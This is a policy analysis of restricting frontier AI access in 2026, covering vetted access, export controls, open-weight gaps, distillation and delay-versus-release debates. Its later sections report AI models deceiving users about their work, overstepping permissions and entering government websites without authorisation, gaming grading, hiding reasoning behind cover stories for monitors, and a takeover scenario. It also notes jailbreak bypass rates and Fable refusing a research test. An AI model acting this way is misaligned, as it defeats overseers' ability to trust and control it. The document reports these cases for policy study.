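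Scientists in poorer countries tend to get access last. GPT-Rosalind was available only in the United States for its first five months. According to *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic restricted that generation of Mythos to a set of American organisations, though it was working with the US government to add foreign partners. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that closed models are often too expensive for poorer countries and hard to adapt to their needs, so many are turning to open ones. A health ministry in a poor country might reasonably choose a weaker model it can keep over a stronger one that a foreign company can switch off.

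Independent researchers who study AI itself also object that vetted users can ask Mythos questions but can't see how Anthropic trained it. *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), from Ai2, a non-profit institute that builds fully open models, argues that outsiders also need the training data and intermediate versions. Researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins, for example, used such material from Ai2's Olmo models to study demographic bias in medical uses of AI. That work is valuable, but a bias in Olmo may not exist in Mythos. People who want to know whether the most powerful models are dangerous have to study those models, and they need the developer's cooperation to do so, as METR did when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

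### Who decides

Vetted access gives a few companies power over other people's research, even if every decision they make is sensible. Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls the result a "permissioned frontier", where scientists need a private company's approval to work with the best tools. He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, but he objects to Fable's hidden limits because Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make.

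An AI company that decides who gets access to its models may be judging its own competitors. Someone has to make such decisions, and few people think everyone should be allowed to work with smallpox. But governments license the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, and licensing authorities don't usually compete with the laboratories they license. Anthropic has its own drug discovery programme, which Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, mentions as one sign that research is moving inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results that the company's scientists obtained partly with Mythos, while it was blocking such work in the most capable model it sold to the public. There may have been good safety reasons for the block, but it gave Anthropic a head start over the people whose applications it would later judge.

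Hammersley also points to a mathematician at Anthropic who used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public. A better example is the internal research model that Anthropic used to speed up the specialist biology tools, since nobody outside the company could have used that model.

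Governments can take control of access too. In June a US order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos, and American organisations got Mythos back first, with the government's approval. The Stimson Center notes that Washington's new interest in screening models followed a public clash over the military use of Claude, and worries that officials could use safety rules to punish a company they dislike. Its main concerns are that restrictions concentrate power over AI in a few hands and divert money and attention from strengthening weak computer systems. It concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns that less scrupulous companies could exploit the precedent.

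Konwinski wants public and philanthropic money to build a research commons, where scientists from many institutions could work with the most advanced models without joining a company. He doesn't propose that companies release everything. The commons would still have to decide whom to admit, but the companies wouldn't control their rivals' access. It would also need a lot of money, and Konwinski admits that its budget wouldn't match those of the largest companies.

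### Whether access widens over time

Defenders of vetted access reply that these are early problems that companies have been fixing quickly, and there is a good deal of evidence for this. In April Anthropic thought that no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version of Mythos. It released one less than three months later, in June, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). By late August it had enrolled the first outside life scientists in its Mythos programme, and by November it was inviting biomedical organisations to apply. Biologists therefore waited between four and seven months, which is a short delay for a drug that takes 12 years to develop.

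Access can also widen as defences improve. Once companies have found and fixed the flaws in their software, a model that finds such flaws is less useful to a criminal. Anthropic now lets ordinary Fable users search for vulnerabilities, but not write the code to exploit them, and it expects its hacking filters to interrupt programmers about 60% less often. Access will probably widen more slowly in biology, because a new vaccine takes much longer to develop than a software patch.

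But each new generation of models can start the wait again. Glasswing had reached organisations in 15 countries by June, but in September Mythos 5.1 went only to American ones. A laboratory that gets every new model six months late stays six months behind, however widely it can eventually use each one. Ordinary models also get more filters as they improve, so honest users can lose help they already had. Opus 5 answered Quick's question about saponin, but its more capable successor, which has stronger safeguards, refused to.

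Companies could replace some refusals with monitoring. By default, Anthropic keeps records of Mythos use for 30 days so it can look for misuse afterwards. OpenAI's Discovery tier also combines easier access with closer monitoring. This suits a laboratory that wants quick answers and has no confidential data to protect, but hospitals may not want to leave confidential data with an AI company. Anthropic is building a system that keeps the records on the customer's infrastructure. Monitoring works only if someone notices the misuse before the attacker has learned enough to continue without the AI.

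AI companies could also widen access by giving many more verified scientists a slightly weaker model with looser filters. Anthropic's verification programme for life scientists already includes some Opus and Sonnet models. Scientists might not lose much by using a weaker model. In Anthropic's own test of protein design, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, compared with 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. But the small gap is also a reason for caution, because the weaker model may be nearly as useful as the stronger one to someone designing a toxin.

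## Whether restrictions on public access can last

Premise 4 of the case against withholding is that restrictions on public access would not last. A company may be able to hold back its own model, and a government may be able to force it to, even if neither can keep the same capability from everyone else. In 2026, companies and the US government both succeeded in restricting particular models. But open-weight models tend to reach similar abilities within about three to ten months, after which the restriction covers only one company's product.

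### What a company can do alone

A company that runs a model only on its own computers can keep it there for as long as it likes. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They estimate that Anthropic waited about 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable, the public version.

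A company that delays releasing a model loses customers. OpenAI and Anthropic together have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, so if either withholds its best model for four months, the other will probably release at least one in the meantime. Some companies accept that loss, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, but restricting their own model doesn't stop a competitor from training a similar one.

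### The June 2026 export order

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved organisations. Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring every foreign national from both models. It did this using export controls, which normally restrict the sale of weapons and sensitive technology abroad. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the ban included foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to shut both models down for everyone, and did so that night. Its older models stayed available.

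Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials told the company they had learned of a way around the safeguards that keep Fable users from Mythos's hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw unlocked those abilities in only one instance, and that the same method worked on other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had taken no action against. It objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a narrow flaw, and argued that the same standard, applied generally, would stop nearly all new releases.

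Outsiders had no good way to check who was right. Some saw the order as punishment, because the administration had already been fighting Anthropic over military contracts. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI policy, couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on one company or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had supplied the legal basis for the order by advertising how dangerous its model was.

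In the last week of June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to bring the controls back. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also promised to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release.

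A government can therefore cut off worldwide access to a closed model in an evening, without a new law, if it has jurisdiction over the company that runs the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the episode the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The controls ended because the two sides made a deal, and nothing suggests that users had found a way around them. So the episode doesn't support Premise 4 if the premise means that governments can't enforce a restriction.

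The threat of another order probably matters too. In the same month, the government asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI complied even though its chief executive said publicly that the process wasn't optimal.

But export controls are a very imprecise tool for this problem. The government was worried about a flaw in Fable's safeguards, which an American criminal could exploit as easily as a foreign one, yet the order restricted access by nationality. It locked out some of the engineers who might have helped repair the flaw. It was also hard to apply, because many people use Claude through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig warns that a business could break such an order if a foreign employee worked with a sales or coding tool that used Fable in the background. Anthropic ended up cutting off millions of Americans whom the order didn't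 cover.

The order also showed foreign customers how much they depend on the US government. Some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch" and said the EU needed AI of its own. If foreign customers move to models that nobody can switch off, the US government will have less control the next time.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The Commerce Department could recall Fable because Fable ran on computers Anthropic controlled. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out weeks later, and no order could recall the copies people had downloaded.

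*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models on a general index of AI ability. The gap is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well as an open-weight model and the day the open-weight model's parameters became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

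Other estimates of the gap are longer, especially for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, found in October 2026 that the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* shows that the gap depended on the task. On short tasks that each test one hacking skill, the best open-weight model matched closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it only matched one from nearly seven months earlier.

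The estimates differ partly because open-weight models catch up faster on some skills than on others. A single general score can hide a long gap in the skill that matters most to an attacker.

Developers can also prepare for well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their chosen benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable for their own work. If the private tests measure real ability better, restrictions last longer than the headline figures suggest.

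The measured gap also depends on the starting date. Raschka counts from the day a closed model reached the public, and acknowledges that companies may have had equally good models in private before that. Suppose a company finishes a model, keeps it in-house for four months and then releases it, and an open-weight model matches it three months later. Raschka's method gives a gap of three months, but the capability became available to everyone seven months after the company first had it. The longer figure is more relevant to testing Premise 4.

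The best example of a restricted capability spreading is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software entirely by itself. In May, Anthropic's Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, only about four months after Anthropic's announcement. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write for Anthropic that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". Barry's longer estimate of GLM-5.3's lag comes from an index that combines several tests, so the model may have caught up with Mythos Preview in building attacks while still trailing in other parts of hacking.

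Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in describing Z.ai's models as dangerous. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Such models may still be further behind the best American ones than some tests suggest. In June Axios cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up, but CAISI judged GLM-5.3's predecessor "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

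When an open-weight model catches up, people also get the capability without most of the protection. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Even a well-protected open-weight model wouldn't stay protected for long, because anyone with the parameters can retrain it to stop refusing.

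It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's figures for the gap in hacking ability fell between 2025 and 2026, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag in general ability at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Cloutier and colleagues see a cycle in which a leading company makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first closed model built for step-by-step reasoning, and 4.8 to six months to match the first closed models built to do long tasks as agents.

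### How a capability spreads

The simplest way for a rival to catch up is to build an equally good model itself. It doesn't need to repeat all of the leader's discoveries, because a successful product proves that the goal is achievable, and researchers publish many of the methods. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes Kimi K3 as the result of a Chinese laboratory making good use of known ingredients such as data, algorithms and tools. No restriction on the public's use of Fable or Mythos would stop a rival from doing the same. Only a lack of chips, data or skilled people would slow it down.

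A rival can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions or tasks and training its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to get good answers from scratch. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. People disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), cites an unnamed American official who said Washington sees it as the main reason, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several.

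Withholding a model makes it harder for rivals to copy through distillation, a point that critics of withholding tend to miss. A rival can distil a model only if it can query it, so a company that keeps a model in-house, or gives access to only a few hundred vetted organisations, prevents most distillation. Raschka's three-month gap is for models that anyone could use, and therefore distil. Rivals might take longer to match a model that the public had never used, but nobody can say how much longer, because that depends on how important distillation is to catching up.

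Theft is much faster than either method. A thief who copies a model's parameters gets its full capability at once, although running a frontier model still takes a lot of expensive hardware. A government that stole a model would have good reason to keep it secret, so other people might gain nothing. The restriction would then have failed to stop the attacker with the most resources, and the company might not know.

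### Rebuilding a tool from its paper

Scientists who withhold a dangerous tool usually still publish a paper about it. In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and SecureBio tested whether AI agents could use such papers to rebuild specialised AI tools for biology. If agents can do this, keeping a tool's code private may offer little protection.

For *ReproBAIT* (2026), Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues chose three tools of increasing complexity. The simplest was an unnamed commercial program for designing drug-like molecules, and its code is secret. ProteinMPNN chooses a sequence of building blocks for a protein of a given shape. RFdiffusion3, which Claude used in Anthropic's protein-design experiment, invents new protein shapes.

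Each agent had 12 hours, one fairly modest graphics chip (an A10) and no internet. It got the data it needed to train the tool and either the paper's abstract or its full text. Muthupandiyan and colleagues then scored what the agent had built on a task it hadn't seen and divided the result by the original tool's score, so 100% means the two did equally well. They ran every combination three times, for 72 attempts in all. They also tried to include Claude Fable 5, but it refused.

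| Agent | Molecule-design tool: abstract / paper | ProteinMPNN: abstract / paper | RFdiffusion3: abstract / paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6% / 100.7% | 101.0% / 109.5% | 19.6% / 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8% / 99.5% | 82.1% / 90.5% | Copied known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7% / 99.2% | 87.1% / 92.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5% / 99.9% | 67.9% / 76.7% | 2.1% / 18.2% |

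These are averages over three attempts. All four agents matched the secret molecule-design tool using only the abstract. Kimi K3 and Qwen are open-weight models, so nobody could have stopped a person from using them for this. The average attempt cost about $13 for the molecule-design tool and $19 for ProteinMPNN.

The first column is less impressive than it looks, because the score was just the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid. Valid molecules aren't hard to generate, and they may still be useless as drugs or poisons. ProteinMPNN was a better test, since the agent's tool had to predict the building blocks of natural proteins from the proteins' shapes. But ProteinMPNN came out in 2022 and its code is public, so the agents may have reproduced it from memory. An AI judge found possible signs of this in 17 of the 24 ProteinMPNN attempts and in three of the 24 attempts at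 the molecule-design tool.

No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it had filled its tool with known protein structures to look up. Two of Opus 5's attempts reached about 58% and 60% of the original's score, but nearly all of their proteins lacked beta sheets, a common structure that appeared in 98 of 100 proteins from RFdiffusion3. The agents may have had too little computing power. When Muthupandiyan and colleagues ran RFdiffusion3's own training code for 12 hours on the same chip, the resulting model scored zero.

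The test provides little evidence about frontier models, which take far more computing power to train than one chip can supply in 12 hours. It is most relevant to specialised biological tools, and it should worry developers of those tools who rely on keeping code secret. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful tools of this kind, and that efforts to prevent this need to adapt. The researchers in the UK test gave the agents the right training data, which was a big advantage. Restricting access to dangerous biological data may therefore work better than hiding code, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that governments and scientists explore it.

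### What could lengthen the gap

Restricting access to chips is the most obvious way to slow a rival that builds its own models. Chinese companies had avoided import limits on advanced Nvidia chips by renting them in foreign data centres. Since 19 November 2026, American rules have required a licence for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

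Less frequent releases would lengthen the gap even if each new model were just as close to the leaders at release. Suppose a laboratory releases a model every six months, and each one starts three months behind. The gap grows to nine months just before the next release and averages six. With one release a year, it grows to 15 months and averages nine.

However, other companies, not all of them Chinese, would still release open-weight models in between. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind the leading closed models when it came out on 1 December. Even if every Chinese laboratory stopped releasing such models, Ergo would keep the general gap at about six months for now. The American government would have to restrict American open-weight models as well to lengthen the gap much further. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the government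 debated a ban on open models in the summer and decided against it.

AI companies can make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and looking for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions. They can't stop it completely while they sell answers to the public, because a determined rival can spread its questions over many accounts. Better security against theft has fewer drawbacks, since it takes nothing away from honest users.

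A more selective approach is to leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. AISI and its research partners found that this can resist harmful retraining more than ten times as effectively as safeguards added later, without making the model much worse at other things. Open-weight models could then catch up in general ability but stay far behind in virology, for example. But their developers would have to agree to this, and a company that wants its model to be good at biology has a reason to refuse.

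Rivalry with China makes restrictions harder to sustain, and it is why David Sacks objects to them. At the time of the June restrictions, Axios reported that use of Chinese open-weight models had surged in the previous weeks as customers tried to save money. Some of those customers might have chosen Chinese models anyway. But if an American restriction drives more people to Moonshot or Z.ai, their spending helps fund the models that will make the restriction pointless.

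Most of the companies arguing about open models have money at stake. CTech's *The battle over open AI models intensifies* points out that limits on such models could protect OpenAI and Anthropic from cheaper competitors, while Nvidia, whose chief executive shared an open letter supporting open models, sells the chips that run them. Meta's models lag behind the leaders', so it gains from a market that nobody dominates. Amodei would restrict hostile governments' access to advanced chips and require safety tests for highly capable models, but he says he doesn't want a blanket ban. Chip controls need cooperation only from the few countries that make the chips, but a testing requirement in the United States wouldn't bind a company that publishes its model in China.

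### What defenders can do in a few months

Some people think the gap is already too short to matter. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that it is too late to contain the technology and that organisations should prepare for attackers with powerful AI instead of debating who may use Mythos. That is good advice, but preparation takes time, and a restriction can provide some of that time. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare.

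The main example of restricted access is Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview. The defenders Anthropic gave access to found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. However, each flaw remains a risk until a programmer fixes it and people install the update.

Suppose that defenders find 10,000 flaws on the first day of a restriction, that programmers can fix 400 a week, and that a fix takes four weeks to reach most users. These last two figures are invented. If the restriction lasts *W* weeks, the number of flaws that users are protected from when it ends is

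400 × (*W* − 4).

A gap of six months, or 26 weeks, would protect users from 8,800 flaws, nearly all of them. A gap of three months, or 13 weeks, would protect them from only 3,600. Halving the gap reduces the benefit to defenders by more than half because the four-week wait for updates stays the same. If software companies delivered fixes in one week instead of four, the three-month restriction would protect users from 4,800 flaws, a third more.

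That delay between writing a fix and delivering it is also dangerous in itself. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive them* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes experiments on the Firefox browser, whose developers publish fixes before users get the update. GLM-5.3 used the published fixes to identify the flaws they repaired and build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. So once attackers have a capable open-weight model, each new fix briefly helps them too, which makes it more valuable to deliver fixes before such a model arrives.

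The months gained by restricting Mythos weren't enough to finish fixing software flaws. In October 2026, companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people in the field began to call the month "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) says the risks of AI hacking started to become real with these disclosures, and expects the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. Nobody knows how much worse October would have been if attackers had got a model like Mythos in April.

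### Why a temporary restriction can be worth having

The strongest reply to Premise 4 is that restrictions can be useful if they last long enough, even though every one will eventually fail. Similarly, a flood barrier that holds for six hours is useful if a town needs five hours to evacuate.

The value of the extra time depends on how long the defence takes to build. If defenders start work when a company first has a dangerous model, and attackers get a similar one when the restriction ends, people are exposed for the time the defence takes minus the length of the restriction. With a six-month restriction, a defence that takes six months leaves no exposure. A defence that takes a year leaves people exposed for six months instead of a year. A vaccine programme that takes four years leaves them exposed for three and a half years, only an eighth less than without the restriction.

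A temporary restriction therefore protects much better against hacking, where programmers can repair many flaws in weeks, than against a new pathogen. This weakens the case for withholding, because an engineered pandemic is the more plausible route to an existential catastrophe. Reducing exposure to such a danger by an eighth could still be very valuable, but only if governments use the six months to prepare. If they do nothing, the restriction only postpones the whole period of danger.

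Companies can also restrict each new model in turn. If open-weight models stay six months behind, and the leading companies hold back the most dangerous abilities of every new generation for that long, defenders will always have a six-month lead, even though each restriction is temporary. Restrictions could therefore last if companies keep renewing them, but honest users without special access would always be six months behind as well.

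Such a policy works only while the leading companies are willing to restrict their models. If Moonshot or another developer of open-weight models took the lead, it could publish a new capability immediately, and defenders would get it at the same time as everyone else.

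## Whether holding back release makes anyone safer

A restriction that holds for six months gives defenders six months to prepare for attacks by people who would use the model. It doesn't reduce the danger from the model itself, because the developer keeps running it. Withholding a model from the public therefore makes people safer only if public use was the main danger. Both sides tend to overlook this when they argue about whether the extra safety is worth the lost benefits.

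### What OpenAI's cancelled release prevented

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misleading users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. According to Zeff, OpenAI was dropping the release altogether to work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable, though the Associated Press called the decision a delay.

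The scientists who commented to the Science Media Centre mostly welcomed the decision. Baronchelli said that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that OpenAI hadn't released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, who leads the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, wanted independent oversight because the decision had depended on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield asked for enforceable rules led by governments, and did not see slowing down as the main issue.

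The decision protected customers, because an agent that can reach someone's files and accounts, oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did could cause a lot of trouble. It's much less clear that cancelling the release reduced any existential risk. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a short summary of the Journal's story, says OpenAI would use the same base model for further research. By late November the public could use a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

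OpenAI's pause in training a week earlier was aimed more directly at loss of control. The company had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by getting into government websites without authorisation. Beaumont quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

### The models that staff don't trust

The employees who spoke to Mills in November were worried about models stronger than GPT-6.1 Astra. They said the best unreleased systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had proved difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Part of the problem is that models learn to game the grading in training, as Christiano worries, and more capable models are better at it.

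Researchers used to catch much of this by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models show less of their reasoning, sometimes hide it entirely, and sometimes write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. One researcher expects that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If so, a company that holds back a model until it passes safety tests could still release one that has learned to deceive the testers.

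Some insiders would keep such models for the companies' own use and let outsiders benefit through products in science, mathematics and business. This doesn't fit the problem they describe, because if a company can't contain a model in its own tests, keeping it in-house won't contain it either. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models, and that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but didn't address internal use.

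Mills's sources are anonymous, and outsiders can't test the models they describe. But the general point doesn't depend on those sources, because the attack on Hugging Face also supports it. OpenAI never meant to release the prototype mainly responsible for the attack, so no rule about public release would have prevented it.

### How a private model can shape its successors

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that the blog AI Futures Notes published in July 2026, argues that delay can be the reckless option, even though it usually sounds like the cautious one. The essay focuses on the risk of a takeover, either by an AI with goals that no human has or by an AI acting for a small group of people.

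1. A company finishes a model and uses it for AI research before the public can use it.
2. That model helps to build a more capable successor.
3. The successor's goals depend on the model that built it. If the builder is misaligned, or loyal to only a few people, the successor probably will be too.
4. After enough rounds, the company has a model that could take over if the public had access to it, and somebody will probably release it.
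5. By then, a safety test before release comes too late, because the decisive mistake was letting an untrustworthy model run the research.

The fourth step needs the most defence, since a company could in principle withhold such a model for ever. The author thinks this is very unlikely to work. The model might appear safe, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape, or someone might steal it. It would also be extremely useful, and competitors would be close behind.

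The essay illustrates this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a system called Agent-4 takes over a company's AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. One of Agent-5's successors kills everyone in 2030, and a release test in 2029 would have made no difference.

The essay's other argument is that the gap between private and public models is dangerous. If the best model is secret, officials, voters and outside researchers prepare for weaker AI than already exists. The company gains power over everyone else, and safety researchers elsewhere can't use the model in their work or study it. The author thinks that giving a few chosen partners access undoes only a small part of this harm.

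The same delay also does more harm when AI is advancing faster. Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, about three and a half months before it released Fable. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models' efficiency at choosing experiments doubled every 14 months in the period before December 2025. At that rate, a delay of three and a half months would have made the company's model about 1.2 times as efficient as the public's (2^(3.5/14)). At the more recent rate of one doubling every three months, the factor is about 2.2.

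Some laws may accidentally widen the gap because they apply when a company releases a model, not when it starts using one internally. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a catastrophic risk assessment before publicly releasing a frontier model.

The essay tentatively recommends that a company not delay releasing a model unless it also slows development and its own use of the model. For models that can nearly automate AI research, the essay goes further and says companies should ideally release them before using them for that research. This recommendation resembles Patel's 90-day rule.

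The third step describes the near future better than the present. People still check much of what AI researchers produce, and Epoch's tests suggest they need to. A flaw in today's model therefore has a fair chance of affecting only one company for a while. The claim about public awareness is also weaker than it looks, because people can learn about a model without using it. An attack by a prototype that the public never used helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and METR's investigators publicly explained how it happened.

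### Misuse and rivals

The essay's author also takes seriously the case for holding back, because public release gives attackers the model too. The author expects real trade-offs once a model has more than a negligible chance of enabling a catastrophe. Holding back the first such model would probably reduce misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because gradual release teaches people about the dangers and lets more defenders prepare. The author thinks delay is probably harmful in the longer term, because a future superintelligence may invent the worst weapons, and how well society copes with them will depend on how well it has handled AI until then.

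The answer may also differ by threat. Biological attacks are harder to defend against than hacking, but blocking dangerous biology questions does less harm to defenders than blocking hacking questions. This is an argument for releasing a model with filters, as Anthropic did with Fable.

According to the essay, restricting each new model in turn could give defenders a permanent lead, but the arrangement would be fragile. It would be expensive, and if a company suddenly abandoned the policy, society would face one large jump in capability instead of several small ones.

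The author calls speeding up rivals "plausibly the biggest downside" of release. Competitors can distil a public model or use it for their own AI research, which brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this, but gives no numbers. Holding back release to protect a lead makes people safer only if the leading company uses the extra months to proceed carefully rather than race ahead.

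Finally, delaying release might be a first political step towards slower development. According to the essay, people who support delays for that reason should admit it, at least to themselves.

### Amodei's plan to slow development

Slowing development affects the models a company keeps private as well as those it releases. Amodei proposed slowing it in three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

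The first step is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators, such as METR's staff, the kind of access employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains models and the finished products. Government supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed to this step on its own, and by November, according to Amodei, the evaluators had begun work. This step would help even if nobody slowed down, because outsiders would know about internal models before release.

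In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to how fast they advance. Some of that coordination is legally difficult without government support. The third step is to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, chiefly China's, that each side can verify. In November Amodei also outlined a law consisting of risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing.

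Amodei thinks his objection to the 2023 pause letter no longer applies. He writes that studying the weak models of that time to learn about misaligned agents was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology. The models of 2026 do cheat, deceive and attack computers, so researchers can study the real problem. This is a good reason to think a delay would be more useful now than in 2023. But by the same reasoning, a delay might be even more useful next year, so it is unclear when to slow down.

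Pacing would delay benefits for everyone, though Amodei expects progress to "still seem fast" and people would keep the models they have. Suppose that it delayed advanced AI by a year, and that the treatments this AI would bring could prevent half of the world's 62 million deaths a year. The delay would then cost 31 million lives. If every life counts equally, it's worth that price if it lowers the risk that everyone dies by more than

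31 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.38%,

or about 1 in 265. If the total risk is 10%, the extra year has to remove roughly a twenty-sixth of it, which seems achievable if safety research works at all. If the total risk is 0.5%, the year has to remove three quarters of it. So people who disagree about pacing may simply disagree about how big the risk is.

### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond the delay itself. Amodei's plan avoids some of them. A pause that comes too early can look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Amodei makes a similar complaint about 2023. A temporary pause can also become a permanent ban, or cause a recession that leaves people fighting over limited resources. Those dangers are smaller if companies keep training models, but more slowly.

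Other items on the list apply to pacing almost as well as to a full stop. Badly designed rules can slow useful products with paperwork while doing nothing about the real risks. An exemption for national security can push AI work into the military, where fewer people can see it. Enforcement can require powerful surveillance. A slowdown also leaves people facing attacks by existing AI for longer without the better defences that stronger AI might provide, a realistic worry after the hacking of autumn 2026.

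Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. He also accepts that even a failed campaign might attract money to safety research.

Governments worry most that development will carry on somewhere else. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a leading country and a rival six months behind it that at first gets 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader halts, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, not six, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But if the rival races on, some rules that make the leader's own AI safer increase the danger to the world, because they slow the leader late in development and the rival draws level when the technology is most dangerous.

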